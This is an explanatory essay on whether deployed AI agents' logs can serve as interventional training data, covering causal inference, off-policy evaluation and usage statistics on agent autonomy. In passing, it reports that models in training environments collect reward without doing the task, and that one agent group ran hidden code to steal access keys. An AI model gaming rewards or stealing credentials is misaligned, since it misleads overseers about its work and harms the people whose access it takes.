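# Deployment as a source of interventional experience for AI agents

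## What the objection says and what deployment might add

Interventional experience is data in which a learner chose an action and then observed what followed. Language models begin with almost none of it, because they learn first from text, which mostly records what others did and saw. Only later do they practise acting, usually in simulated workspaces. Companies then deploy them as agents, which use tools to run code, send email or fill in forms for real users. Deployment generates a large amount of interventional experience, but how much of it could be used in further training is an open question.

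Some critics hold that a model trained on text will never plan well in unfamiliar situations, and a few find this reassuring because it would make the model less dangerous. If deployment can supply the missing interventional experience, there is less reason to expect this limit or to rely on it for safety.

### From text to agent

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes how they were made in more detail than most developers publish. The developers first pretrained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. The model predicted each next token, and training adjusted its weights to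 make the token that actually came next more probable. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining material were synthetic rather than written by people, but none of the material recorded this model's own actions. The model then trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens, including step-by-step records of agents at work, still only by predicting the next token.

A model starts acting during reinforcement learning, when it works inside a training environment, a simulated workspace that engineers can reset. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI, describe a typical case. The environment contains a software project with a bug and a set of failing tests. The model reads files, edits them and runs the tests, and each of these actions is a tool call. One complete attempt, including every action and observation, is a rollout. At the end, a grading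 program runs the tests and assigns a number, the reward. The model makes many attempts at the same task, and training updates the weights to make the steps in the better-scoring attempts more likely. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing. Several interviewees therefore wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts of a task.

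A policy is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Training changes the policy gradually, and developers save versions, called checkpoints, along the way. The K2-Horizon team published 380 of them. Rollouts from the version now in training are on-policy data. Rollouts from an older checkpoint, another company's model or a person are off-policy, and they show the successes and mistakes of a different policy from the one that needs correcting.

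After release, the model's weights stop changing. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer from Transformer, points out that praise or complaints in a chat don't change them.

### Records and experiments

Suppose a hospital gives a drug mainly to its sickest patients. It gives the drug to 160 of its 200 severe cases and 40 of its 200 mild ones. The drug cuts the death rate from 50 to 40 per cent among severe cases and from 10 to 5 per cent among mild ones. But anyone who only counts deaths in the records will think the drug causes deaths, because 66 of the 200 patients who took it died, compared with 36 of the 200 who did not.

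If a coin flip decides who gets the drug, on average 45 of 200 patients die with it and 60 of 200 die without it. The drug is the same, but in the records, severity influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. With the coin flip, severity no longer influences who gets the drug.

The hospital's files are observational data because they record what someone else did, for reasons the files may not include. The coin-toss trial produces interventional data for whoever runs it. An analyst who knows how ill each patient was can adjust the observational data to account for it, but often nobody recorded that information.

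### The objection at full strength

A model fresh from pretraining is like someone who has read patients' files but never treated a patient. In *Richard Sutton*, Patel interviewed Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and the most uncompromising of the critics. Sutton claims that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. To him, experience means doing things and seeing the result, whereas a language model learns from examples of what people did in particular situations. Patel objected that a model will predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton answered that such a prediction has no substance, because the model does not change when the prediction is wrong.

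Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give a more exact version of the objection in *Shaking the foundations*. They imagine two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, at even odds. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model then learns from recordings that don't include the expert's knowledge, so in its data the prize is always in the box that gets opened. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with probability 1, although the correct probability is 1/2. It treats its own guess as evidence of where the prize is, as though someone who knew had made the choice. Ortega and colleagues showed that the remedy is for the model to treat its own actions as interventions, which means learning from their effects but not from the fact that it took them.

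If passive training cannot produce a causal model, planning in particular should suffer, because the agent will fail somewhere once conditions shift. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that stays within a set distance of the best possible performance, across a large enough range of changes to its surroundings, must have learned an approximate causal model of them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a long-standing critic of language models, applied the objection to current products in an April 2026 talk. According to Brown University (2026), he said that almost no agentic system can predict the outcome of its actions. His slides, available from French Tech Journal (2026), describe agents built on language models as a direct mapping from situation to action, with no means of imagining the effect.

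The objection can be reassuring, because a system that cannot foresee the effects of its actions would make a poor saboteur. Any long plan in unfamiliar conditions depends on that foresight. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), Pearl, whose theory of causation underlies much of the debate, said that perhaps it was a blessing that ChatGPT was so stupid, and that perhaps people were safe for now from creating a dangerous new species. But he also said ChatGPT was already dangerous in the hands of dictators and greedy businesses, and that kind of misuse does not require the machine to plan anything.

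### What survives of it

Text can include the results of interventions, because people write down their experiments and what came of them. Pearl had argued that observation alone could never answer questions about intervention, but he conceded to Mackenzie that this restriction no longer holds when the data are text.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, tested this with an invented language. They built 59,049 causal systems of four variables each, wrote strings reporting noisy results of interventions on them, and trained a modest model to predict the next token. For most systems, the training text also included worked answers to counterfactual questions, such as what one variable would have been if someone had set another to −2. For 1,000 systems, it included only the intervention results. On counterfactual questions about those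 1,000, the model's predicted averages were off by 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a naive baseline. These were toy systems, but the model reached this accuracy without having intervened on any of them itself.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent purely to imitate recordings of an expert. The expert altered each of five variables in turn, watched the effects, and then used the findings to push one chosen variable as high as possible. Variable D never influenced variable E in the recordings but strongly influenced it in the test. The agent still ran its experiments, used the new link and came close to the best possible score. A passive learner can therefore learn a method of experimenting and use it, provided it can experiment after training.

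Passive training can teach a model something about causation, because text includes the results of experiments that people ran and described, and it can teach a method for running more. The objection still holds for results that nobody has obtained, such as what happens when a particular agent changes a particular company's billing system.

Current agents also experiment unreliably. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) asked agents to work out the design of a hidden machine that accepts some strings of symbols and rejects others. The agents could test individual strings or guess the full design. They sometimes succeeded, but success dropped sharply as the machine grew, and classic algorithms were far more reliable and efficient. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), agents could use a simulator to preview results.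 Some used it less than 1 per cent of the time, and agents misused its predictions in roughly 15 per cent of cases.

Training environments already give models practice at acting, so the objection applies less to a finished agent than to a freshly pretrained model. But the practice leans heavily towards work that a program can check. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another open model, describes more than 10,000 environments made from real software issues in nine programming languages. Models practise office work largely in cloned applications, many of which are buggy, according to a researcher whom Barber and Denain interviewed. Models also find ways to collect the reward without doing the task, and any damage they do is undone when the environment resets.

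### The proposal

Millions of deployed agents already act and see the results, and the proposal is to train on what they see. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) complain that developers throw this experience away, and they built a loop to recover it. The model extracts written lessons from logs of its own actions and is then trained to behave the same way without the lessons as it does with them. The improved model goes back into use and collects new logs. It got better at its tasks over successive rounds, but these tasks were two text-based puzzle games, which are very different from office work.

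Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, retrained a code-completion model at Tencent on the code that programmers finally left in place after seeing its suggestions. The share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent, a large gain from live use. But the training target was what a person wrote, often in place of the model's attempt, which makes it closer to imitation than to learning from the consequences of an action. So this data, though it came from a real product, is less clearly the right kind than the other study's, which came from a toy setting.

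People who say models "learn on the job" often conflate memory within a session, retraining on logs and online reinforcement learning. Within a session, an agent's earlier actions and their results stay in its context window, the text it can process at once. If a command fails, the agent can use the error message in its next attempt. Lampinen's agent adapted to its test this way, with no change to its weights. Some products also save notes between sessions, but as Transformer explains, these are stored in a separate database and the weights don't change.

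Retraining on logs does change the weights, in occasional batches. A developer collects logs from a released model, filters them, and trains a new version on them, usually mixing in older data because training only on new data can erase what the model learned before. The new version therefore learns from records of an earlier checkpoint's behaviour.

Online reinforcement learning runs in a short cycle that serves a checkpoint, collects the results of its actions, turns them into rewards, updates the weights, and serves the new checkpoint. The data stay close to on-policy, and a mistake from the last update can show up in the next batch.

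How far any of this can answer the objection depends on five tests.

1. Are the data interventional? The agent must have chosen the action and the log must show what followed from it, a requirement that causal inference makes exact. A record of a user's own edits may show neither.
2. Are the actions broad and consequential? Endless small code edits would say little about running a negotiation or a laboratory, however many of them there were.
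3. May developers use the records? Agents work among other people's files and messages, and the servers that do the training usually have no access to the user's side.
4. Do the records yield a usable signal? Real tasks seldom come with a grader. A user who closes the window may be satisfied or fed up, and nobody can reset a sent email and try it 64 times.
5. How fast does the loop run? Some consequences take months to appear, and until they do there is nothing to train on, however quickly the developer can update the weights.

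## When a deployment log counts as interventional data

Judea Pearl's theory of causation distinguishes P(outcome | action) from P(outcome | do(action)). The first is how often the outcome follows when someone happened to take the action. The second is how often it would follow if someone imposed the action on every case, regardless of what normally determines the action. In the hospital example, P(death | drug) is 0.33, the death rate in the records, and P(death | do(drug)) is 0.225, the rate in the coin-flip trial. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome. The do-operator removes severity's influence on the action but keeps its influence on the outcome.

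*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) calls observing "seeing" and intervening "doing". A deployment log counts as interventional data for a learner if the learner can work out the effects of doing from the log without guessing at causes it leaves out.

### Why an agent's own actions qualify

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) explains that the two quantities agree once you hold fixed everything that directly influenced the action. An analyst can rarely do that for a doctor's decisions, but for an agent's it is nearly automatic. The model computes a probability for each possible action from the text in its context window, and software then picks one at random with those probabilities. The user may be in a hurry, or the project may contain a broken file that the agent hasn't opened. Either could change how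 the session ends, but can affect the agent's action only through the text the model saw. Among sessions with the same context, the action is therefore chosen at random with known probabilities.

A deployment log counts as interventional data only if it keeps the context in which the agent acted. Schulte and Poupart require the policy that acted and the policy that learns to have the same observations, a condition they call observation-equivalence. If a developer removes the files an agent read, perhaps for privacy, the learner lacks information that may explain the agent's actions, and those files can become hidden confounders.

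### Learning from what people did

People's actions seldom meet this condition. Schulte and Poupart describe a driver who brakes in response to the tail light of the car in front, when the recording contains only the cars' positions and speeds. Braking then correlates with danger, and a model could conclude that braking causes it. Similarly, a programmer might delete a module because a colleague said it was obsolete, and the tests might still pass. The code editor's log would contain the deletion and the passing tests, but not the conversation. The code-completion model at Tencent trained on human choices of this sort.

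Ortega and colleagues point out that more data doesn't help, even if the recordings include every possible sequence of actions and results, because the hidden facts still influenced which sequences were common. They also simulated a longer version of their box puzzle. An expert plays five slot machines and picks the best one 60 per cent of the time. A model of the expert then plays 20 rounds without being told which machine is best. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs they printed when it treated its own earlier choices as evidence of what the expert knew, but moved towards the best machine in all three when it treated those choices as interventions and learned only from the payouts.

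The same mistake can ruin a log of the agent's own actions. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a developer adds a model's output to its training text and the model learns to predict that output like any other text, the training only confirms the model's biases.

Hidden causes matter more in some tasks than in others. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible when the context reveals nearly everything the person knew. That may be true of a small, self-contained coding task, but probably not of a negotiation, where much of what guides a person is never written down.

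### Estimating a policy that nobody has run

Suppose a developer has a log from an old policy and wants to know how a new one would do. Write x for the context, a for the action and r for the reward. In a given context, the new policy's expected reward is

Σ π_new(a|x) × E[r | x, do(a)],

where the sum runs over the possible actions and E means the average. With no hidden confounder, E[r | x, do(a)] equals E[r | x, a], which the log can supply. Multiplying and dividing by π_old(a|x) gives

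Σ π_old(a|x) × [π_new(a|x) / π_old(a|x)] × E[r | x, a].

The actions in the log already occur with probability π_old, so a plain average over its n sessions estimates this sum:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ r × π_new(a|x) / π_old(a|x),

where the sum now runs over sessions. This is inverse propensity weighting, the propensity being the probability with which the old policy took the action. Sessions count for more if the new policy would have produced them more often. With on-policy data the ratio is 1 and the estimate is just the average reward.

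Suppose a coding agent has 1,000 logged sessions, and its action probabilities are the same in every context. It edits at once with probability 0.9, and users accept 540 of those 900 edits. It runs the tests first with probability 0.1, and users accept 80 of those 100 edits. If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, this policy scores 0.62. For a policy that always tests first, each session where the agent tested first has weight 1/0.1 = 10 and the rest have weight 0, so the estimated score is 80 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.80. For a policy that chooses each action half the time, the weights are 0.5/0.9 for editing at once and 0.5/0.1 for testing first, so the estimate is (300 + 400) / 1,000 = 0.70.

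Here anyone could have read the 0.80 straight off the log. The weighting earns its keep when the agent's probabilities depend on the context. Suppose half of another 1,000 tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent mostly tests first on the hard ones:

| Task | Action | Probability | Sessions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Edit at once | 0.9 | 450 | 360 |
| Easy | Test first | 0.1 | 50 | 45 |
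| Hard | Edit at once | 0.2 | 100 | 30 |
| Hard | Test first | 0.8 | 400 | 200 |

The weighted estimates put the acceptance rate at 70 per cent for always testing first and 55 per cent for always editing at once. The raw rates are in the opposite order, with users accepting 54 per cent of the tested edits and 71 per cent of the immediate ones. Difficulty confounded the raw comparison, but it was part of the information available to the model, so the model's action probabilities can be used to correct for it.

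No such log can show how a particular failed session would have gone if the agent had acted differently. Bareinboim and colleagues put questions like this on a third level, imagining, and Schulte and Poupart show that even an agent's own experience doesn't generally answer them. In the first example, users rejected 360 immediate edits. Testing first would have raised acceptances in those 900 sessions from 540 to about 720, so it would have prevented at least 180 of the failures. But the log can't show whether it would have prevented only 180, or all 360 while spoiling 180 sessions that went well.

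### The method in a live product

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, tried this on Bing, which showed an ad above the search results only if the ad's score cleared a minimum. For five weeks, on part of the traffic, the researchers multiplied that minimum by a random number, usually between about 0.5 and 1.75. They used the resulting 22 million result pages to estimate what would have happened with other minimums. The estimates closely matched the results from a separate group whose minimum was cut by about 18 per cent. The randomisation slightly increased the number of ads above the search results but did not significantly change clicks or revenue.

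Bottou and colleagues found that uncertainty grew sharply outside the range they had tried. They separate two reasons for a poor estimate. If there are too few sessions, the developer can collect more. If the old policy hardly ever did what the new one would do, the developer has to change how the system explores.

The distinction matters even more when a program searches for the best policy instead of comparing two. An unrestricted search would tend to find a policy whose high estimate comes from a few heavily weighted sessions. Bottou and colleagues give those sessions no weight, which makes the estimate a lower bound when rewards can't be negative. They then choose the policy with the highest bound.

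Treating a deployment log as interventional data depends on the isolation assumption, that one trial doesn't affect the next. This was only roughly true at Bing, where people who saw bad ads learned to ignore ads. Users of an agent also learn from each session which tasks to trust it with.

### When the action is a long text

Bing randomised a single number, whereas a language model's reply is a long series of tokens, and its probability is the product of all their probabilities. If a new model gives each token of a 500-token reply a probability 1 per cent higher than the old model did, the ratio for the whole reply is about 145. If each is 1 per cent lower, the ratio is about 0.007. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) finds that with realistic amounts of data most ratios can be near zero, so that the logged outcomes barely affect the estimate.

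Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested reweighting on five versions of a system, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Reweighting ranked pairs of versions correctly 38 per cent of the time, and 47 per cent with evened-out weights, which is no better than guessing. The larger problem was that, when a new version differed meaningfully from the old one, only 19 to 49 per cent of the logged replies were of a kind the new version would typically write. Generating new replies and scoring them with a calibrated language model ranked the pairs correctly 94 per cent of the time.

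That alternative suits chat better than agents. A developer can generate a new reply for a few cents and have it scored, but a command that nobody runs has no consequences to observe. For an agent, weighting larger decisions, such as whether to run the tests, makes more sense than weighting the exact wording. Landesberg and Narayan think reweighting may still work for choices between tools. At Bing, Bottou and colleagues got usable estimates over a much wider range by weighting the ads that users saw instead of the hidden scores behind them. Many different texts can lead an agent to the same command, and if only the command affects the outcome, only its probability matters. It is hard to compute that probability exactly, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all the texts that lead to the command, but a developer could approximate it by sampling the model repeatedly.

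*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) used logs from a deployed health coach to compare policies, treating each turn as a choice of tool and of a concise or detailed style. The estimated combined score was 0.304 for always using a tool and 0.044 for never using one. But the study had seven users and the uncertainty ranges overlapped, so it is more useful as an example of how to apply the method than as evidence about health coaching. The average also hid a likely harm to users with low health literacy and high confidence in themselves, whose estimated tool success and satisfaction were both lower with constant tool use.

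Even the old probabilities can be hard to get. Ozolcer and Bae's log didn't contain them, so they had to reconstruct them with a statistical model. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) deals with logs from an unknown mixture of model configurations, where there is no single π_old to divide by. And according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the software that serves a model and the software that trains it do the arithmetic differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. A capped correction factor reduces the resulting error. A company that wants to learn from deployment should therefore record the model version, the context and the probabilities as each action happens.

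### What spoils a log

The formula requires exploration, which means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. If the agent in the first example had tested first in only 1 per cent of sessions, the estimate for a policy that always tests first would depend entirely on ten sessions, each with a weight of 100. If one of those ten users changed their mind, the estimate would move by 0.1. If the agent never tested first, there would be no estimate, because the ratio would divide by zero and the log would contain no such session, however many sessions the same policy ran.

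Many products use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens and picks from the rest, so the discarded tokens have a logged probability of zero. *Stale but Stable* (2026) disables the cut-off in its training experiments to avoid these zeros. But in a real product, the cut-off prevents some bizarre actions, and a developer has good reason not to let an agent delete a database to learn what the effect would be.

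The first version of HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk, sent activity suggestions at random with fixed odds (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*). Later versions learned when to send walking suggestions but kept the probability of sending one away from both 0 and 1. This probably reduced the benefit to users at the time, but it made the data more useful for designing the next version.

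If the model keeps learning from everyone's sessions while collecting data, what it does for one user depends on what happened to earlier users, so the sessions are not independent. Gazi and colleagues explain that the usual margins of error, which assume independence, are then generally invalid. A developer can be much less certain of results from a large log than its size suggests.

Feedback from a self-selected minority distorts the estimate even when the agent explores well. In the first example, 620 users accepted the edit and 380 rejected it. Suppose 5 per cent of the satisfied users and 20 per cent of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating. The developer receives 31 good ratings and 76 bad ones, an approval rate of 29 per cent when the true rate is 62 per cent. If one action also makes people more likely to leave without rating, even the ranking of the two actions can be wrong. Ozolcer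 and Bae's users rated 80 per cent of turns, an exceptionally high share, but the researchers still had to correct for which users rated which turns. Such corrections can only use recorded facts, which usually don't include whether a user was in a bad mood.

Users who step in midway make the results harder to interpret. Suppose the agent makes a faulty edit, the user stops it and repairs the file by hand, and the tests then pass. The agent's random choice still supports an estimate of the edit's effect, but that effect now includes the user's repair. The estimate would be far too optimistic for an agent working unsupervised. Training on the repair as though the agent had made it brings back hidden confounding, because the user may have known things that were not in the context. Leaving out interrupted sessions is no better, because the agent's actions partly caused the interruptions.

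Some outcomes never reach the log. The 0.80 is an estimate of acceptance. If an accepted edit causes a crash three weeks later on a customer's computer, the session is still logged as a success, and reweighting can't correct that. If testing first mainly prevents late crashes, the log will understate its advantage.

### Experiments by the agent and by the developer

An intervention can also be a whole model version, rather than an agent's action within a session. In an A/B test, software randomly assigns users to one of two versions, and the developer compares the results. Because the software imposes the version, the comparison estimates P(outcome | do(version)) without needing token probabilities. Random assignment is essential because a developer who gives everyone a new version on Tuesday and compares the results with Monday's can't separate the effect of the version from that of the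 day. At Bing, clicks per page varied much more during a day than between two variants of the ad system.

Developers can use an A/B test to decide which version of a model to keep, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, has run such tests on its models. The result provides little direct training signal, because a session may contain 40 tool calls and a difference in average acceptance doesn't show which calls caused it. Random choices within sessions provide more, because they link a particular action in a particular context to what came next, and training can adjust the model's weights accordingly.

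But they reveal little about slow effects. A user who gets careless work for a month may stop bringing the agent difficult tasks, or cancel. By then the user has seen a mixture of thousands of actions, and a log of separate sessions can't show which of them caused the change. An A/B test can detect the loss if each user stays with one version long enough. Bottou and colleagues say such a test typically takes a couple of months. They add that the developer must first build the complete new version, and that traffic limits how many tests can run.

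Random assignment can also fail when users affect one another. Bing could easily split its users into groups, but it couldn't split its advertisers at the same time, because several advertisers compete in every auction. Coding agents have the same problem when two colleagues on a shared project use different versions of the agent. Each agent works on files that the other has changed, so a bug from one can count against the other. The developer can assign whole teams to a version, but this leaves far fewer independent cases to compare.

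## What deployed agents do and how much is at stake

An agent may learn little from even a very large deployment log if the log covers only one field of work, if little depended on what the agent did, or if the agent always did the same thing in the same situation. Breadth of fields, size of consequences and variety of actions are therefore separate questions, and current deployments do better on some than on others.

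### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is one of the most detailed studies of agents in real use. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the paid interface that lets other companies' software call its Claude models. The researchers had Claude classify each tool call using the instructions and conversation that came before it.

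Software engineering accounted for nearly 50 per cent of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent. Actions that appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8 per cent of the sample, or about 8,000 actions.

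Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the researchers averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. These are some of the groups near the top of one scale or the other:

| Kind of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
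| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Risk was mostly low, autonomy varied widely, and few groups scored high on both. One of those few involved hidden code for stealing access keys and scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. But Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest groups were security tests.

The 0.8 per cent figure is a poor guide to how many actions matter, because an action's importance doesn't depend only on whether it can be undone. Nobody can unsend a meeting reminder, but little depends on it. A programmer can usually reverse a faulty patch to a live website, but customers may be unable to buy anything until then.

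To see whole sessions, Anthropic studied Claude Code, its own coding agent. It measured how long each turn lasted, from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. This figure did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks better models can't be the whole explanation and users' growing trust probably contributed.

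Long turns are valuable as interventional experience because the agent makes many decisions in a row without a person stepping in, but they also delay the result that training needs. They are also rare, and in a typical turn the agent works for less than a minute before a person can redirect it.

### How far to trust the figures

The study covers one company's customers. It examines API calls in isolation because Anthropic has no reliable way to link them into sessions. Anthropic also can't tell whether an action, such as a cryptocurrency trade, was real or simulated. If many of the apparently irreversible actions were simulated, the true share of irreversible actions is below 0.8 per cent.

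The estimate of human involvement could be wrong in either direction. The researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that it sometimes detected a person where there was none, so they treat the figure as an upper bound. But customers may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't see.

Counting calls also exaggerates the share of long jobs. Suppose a coding job takes 45 calls and a customer-service job takes 5. If each field produces half of all calls, there are nine customer-service jobs for every coding job, and coding makes up only 10 per cent of jobs. Which count is better depends on what the agent is supposed to learn. The agent can learn what a command does from each call, but a job usually has only one final outcome, so the number of jobs limits how much it can learn about whether a whole approach works.

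*AgentLogs* (2026) collects records from coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It contains 28,487,431 tool calls, at an average of 45.6 per session, or about 625,000 sessions. File operations such as viewing and editing made up 39.9 per cent of the calls, and work in a command shell made up 37.4 per cent. A count of tool types understates the variety of what the agents did, because a shell command can do almost anything a computer can, from listing a folder to wiping a disk.

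### Beyond coding

Anthropic's data end in early 2026, and agents have spread since then. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that Claude sessions increasingly consisted of long-running agentic tasks, and that chat transcripts therefore no longer fully captured how people used AI.

Earlier evidence on the tools available to agents supports this. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked public tools built on MCP, a standard for connecting models to other software, and found that their number rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to about 177,000 in February 2026. Tools for software development received 90 per cent of the downloads. But under a separate classification, general-purpose tools, which let an agent work in an open-ended environment, grew from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads, and 94 per cent of those downloads were of tools that could change things as well as read them. Tools for financial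 transactions also showed some early growth. Downloads don't measure use, so these figures are better evidence of what agents could do than of what they did.

The mix of fields depends heavily on the product. The Decoder reports that software development makes up only 8.7 per cent of use on Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, with 7 per cent for running computer infrastructure, 6.4 per cent for research and 4 per cent for sales operations. The largest use is routine office work, such as gathering scattered data into a spreadsheet or making a checklist for new staff. The skew towards coding in the API study may partly reflect which products existed at the time.

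Consumer agents also take actions that cost money. Meta launched an agent called Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. More than 10 million people set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), and *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) put the total above 11 million by 9 November. Active use is lower, with internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* showing that just over 3 million people prompted Muse at least once a week in the first weeks after its launch. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that a quarter of adopters used it daily, that shopping was the most common use and that the average purchase was over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

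OpenAI launched a rival called Dots in September, at first only for people paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened Dots to $20 subscribers and to users in Europe, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects.

These products raise the stakes more than they widen the range of tasks. Buying shoes and booking a train have real consequences, but they are still errands. An agent may open dozens of pages before it buys anything, so almost all the tool calls are harmless even in a session that ends in a $200 purchase.

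### A small share of a large number

An optimist could answer that a small share of a vast volume is still a lot of experience. Suppose that all deployed agents make 100 million tool calls a day. That figure is not extravagant, since Muse alone would reach it if a quarter of its first 10 million adopters used it each day and each set off 40 calls. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8 per cent, agents would take 800,000 irreversible actions a day, or 292 million a year. If the true rate were half as high, they would still take 400,000 a day.

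But the learner also needs exploration, which sharply reduces the number of useful actions. Suppose nine in ten of the irreversible actions are routine messages such as reminders, which leaves 80,000 a day, and that the agent departs from its usual choice in 1 per cent of these. That makes 800 departures a day, or about 290 a year for each kind of situation if they are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds. With 290 cases, a developer can estimate a success rate of around 50 per cent to within about 6 percentage points, which is enough to detect a large improvement but not a small one.

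Some situations are much more common than others. In one a thousand times rarer than this average, the same rate of departure would produce a single case every three or four years. The optimist is therefore right about common actions such as customer emails and ordinary purchases, where even slight variety soon adds up, but volume helps much less in rare situations.

### What people hand over

Users also decide which situations an agent encounters, and many probably start with tasks where a mistake would do little harm. In NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026), one early user of Muse started by having it clear out old emails.

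Anthropic suggests that agents were adopted first in software partly because their work there is easy to check, since a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take a lot of effort, and sometimes as much expertise as doing it, so people may be slower to trust agents. If so, users have the most reason to hold back in the fields where agents have the least experience to learn from.

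Suppose people have 500 routine bookings, which an agent would get right 95 per cent of the time, and 500 contract disputes, which it would get right 40 per cent of the time. They give it 450 of the bookings and 25 of the disputes. On average, its logged success rate would be 92 per cent, compared with 67.5 per cent if it had handled everything, and the log would contain about 15 failed disputes instead of 300. People can still learn the effects of the agent's actions from its random choices within those 25 disputes, but only for disputes that somebody thought safe to delegate, which are probably the easier ones.

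There is some evidence that people delegate more than trivial work. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on a study of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks. This is compatible with a low share of irreversible actions, because people can delegate a consequential task and still take the consequential action themselves. For example, a person can have Claude draft a reply to a lawyer, then edit and send it themselves.

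People also change what they delegate as they gain trust. New users of Claude Code let it work without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by their 750th session they do so in over 40 per cent. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated, by comparing tasks with freelance job postings, that the value of the typical task rose by about 25 per cent in seven months.

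So users' caution may delay harder work more than prevent it. Anthropic believes that users allow its models less autonomy than the models could handle. The delay matters for the proposal to learn from deployment, because if people delegate a kind of task only once an agent can already do it fairly well, the agent must have acquired most of that ability elsewhere. Deployment can then refine the ability, but agents will seldom first acquire it there. These trends also come almost entirely from coding, where trust is easiest to earn.

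### What companies guard

The companies that run agents place their own limits on consequential actions. Meta requires a separate approval for every purchase by Muse, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Permission to read email doesn't include permission to send it. The work agent from Mistral, a French AI company, stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system, but users can approve a function for the rest of the session, according to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*.

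OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from asking before every action to allowing all actions. Under the setting for low-risk actions, ChatGPT may still need confirmation to send an email, delete something or make a purchase, or it may refuse. OpenAI's workplace agents need human approval by default for actions that change something, according to the *Workspace agents security overview*. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that OpenAI trained ChatGPT's agent to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers.

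When an agent refuses to make a transfer, it can't learn what the transfer would have led to, however many people ask for one. Requiring users' approval has a subtler effect, because the agent sees only the outcomes of the actions they approve. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 purchases, and users approve 900 and later regret 30 of those. The failure rate among completed purchases is 3.3 per cent. If the agent had bought everything without asking, the rate could have been anywhere from 3 to 13 per cent, depending on how many of the 100 rejected purchases would have turned out badly.

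In causal terms, the agent's intervention is proposing the purchase, since the user decides whether it happens. The log can't show how the agent would perform unsupervised, which is also true when users step in midway.

Agents also hand over decisions voluntarily. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, in 35 per cent of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. This is sensible, but it means that the user often picks between two plausible options, and the log records that pick where a random choice by the agent would have been most informative. Claude Code also asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

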